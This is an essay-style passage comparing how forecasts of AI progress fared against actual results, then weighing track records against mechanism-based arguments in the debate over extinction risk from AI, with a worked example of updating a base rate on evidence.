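*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked forecasts about AI itself against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

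Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd points out that sceptics have also been wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

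Tallies of AI forecasts disagree partly because they cover different forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most publicized predictions, and only one of the five settled by September came true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold forecasts with early dates attract attention and are also more likely to fail.

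The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has only two categories, falsified and open, so it has no category for forecasts that came true on time. One of its falsified entries is a 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the champion, but in 1997, about 29 years after the deadline.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review, comes closer to a full count because it grades every forecast it has made. Of 69 forecasts for the years up to 2026, it graded 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The main weakness is that the forecasters grade their own work.

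Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* partly qualifies Todd's conclusion, because it found that forecasters' errors for 2025 were mostly small. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%, but their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. The larger misses in Todd's review came from forecasts that extended into 2026 or beyond.

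All these scores concern what AI can do, how widely people use it or how much money it makes, not how much harm it does. Faster progress weakens the objection that dangerous AI must be many decades away, but it doesn't show whether very capable AI would be dangerous. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, so rapid progress on tests has not always changed society equally rapidly.

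### Track records and mechanisms

The best reason to use track records is that a mistaken argument can be very convincing. Many of Ehrlich's readers could not find the error in his argument that famine was coming, but they could have asked how often similar arguments had failed. Freitas-Groff cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than those based on the details of the case at hand. The best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. This approach comes from problems where people can find many similar cases and see how they ended, which is much harder for AI.

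A track record of past warnings contains no information about the particular danger, which is the best reason to examine the mechanism directly. In 1974, a list of failed doomsday predictions would have made the warning about CFCs look unlikely. The chemistry was a better guide, and scientists could check it by measuring the atmosphere. Andreessen similarly, and reasonably, demands a testable version of the AI warning and asks what would refute it. His own claim that AI cannot have goals because it is not alive is less convincing, because a chess program is not alive either, but it reliably chooses moves that help it win.

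LeCun's main argument was also about a mechanism. In an interview with The Hub before the 2023 debate, he compared making AI safe to making turbojets safe. Engineers could not have made turbojets safe in 1930, before anyone had built one, and he thought it equally premature to expect a safe design for human-level AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI to space probes, which engineers usually cannot repair after launch, and to nuclear reactors, where a fault can grow faster than the operators can respond.

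Neither side needs these examples to be typical. The turbojet illustrates how engineers can learn from failures, and the probe illustrates what happens when they get only one attempt. The two sides disagree about whether people would survive the first serious failures of very powerful AI and have time to correct them. Evidence about how AI systems fail and how reliably developers notice is relevant to that question, but old warnings about coffee or famine are not.

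Forecasters can combine the two approaches by starting from a base rate and adjusting the odds for evidence about the mechanism. If that evidence is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it will not, a starting estimate of 4% rises to about 29%, while one of 0.03% rises only to 0.3%. Freitas-Groff's averages span that range of starting estimates, so even people who agree about the evidence could reach very different final estimates.

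*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* (2026) shows how much a risk estimate can depend on how its inputs are combined. It reaches a 42% chance of doom by reasoning about the individual claims, then lowers this to 17% in an overall estimate. An earlier version of the calculation discounted the reasoning much more heavily, cutting the risk by a factor of more than ten. Most of the increase since then came from changing the discount, and only a modest part from new evidence about AI.
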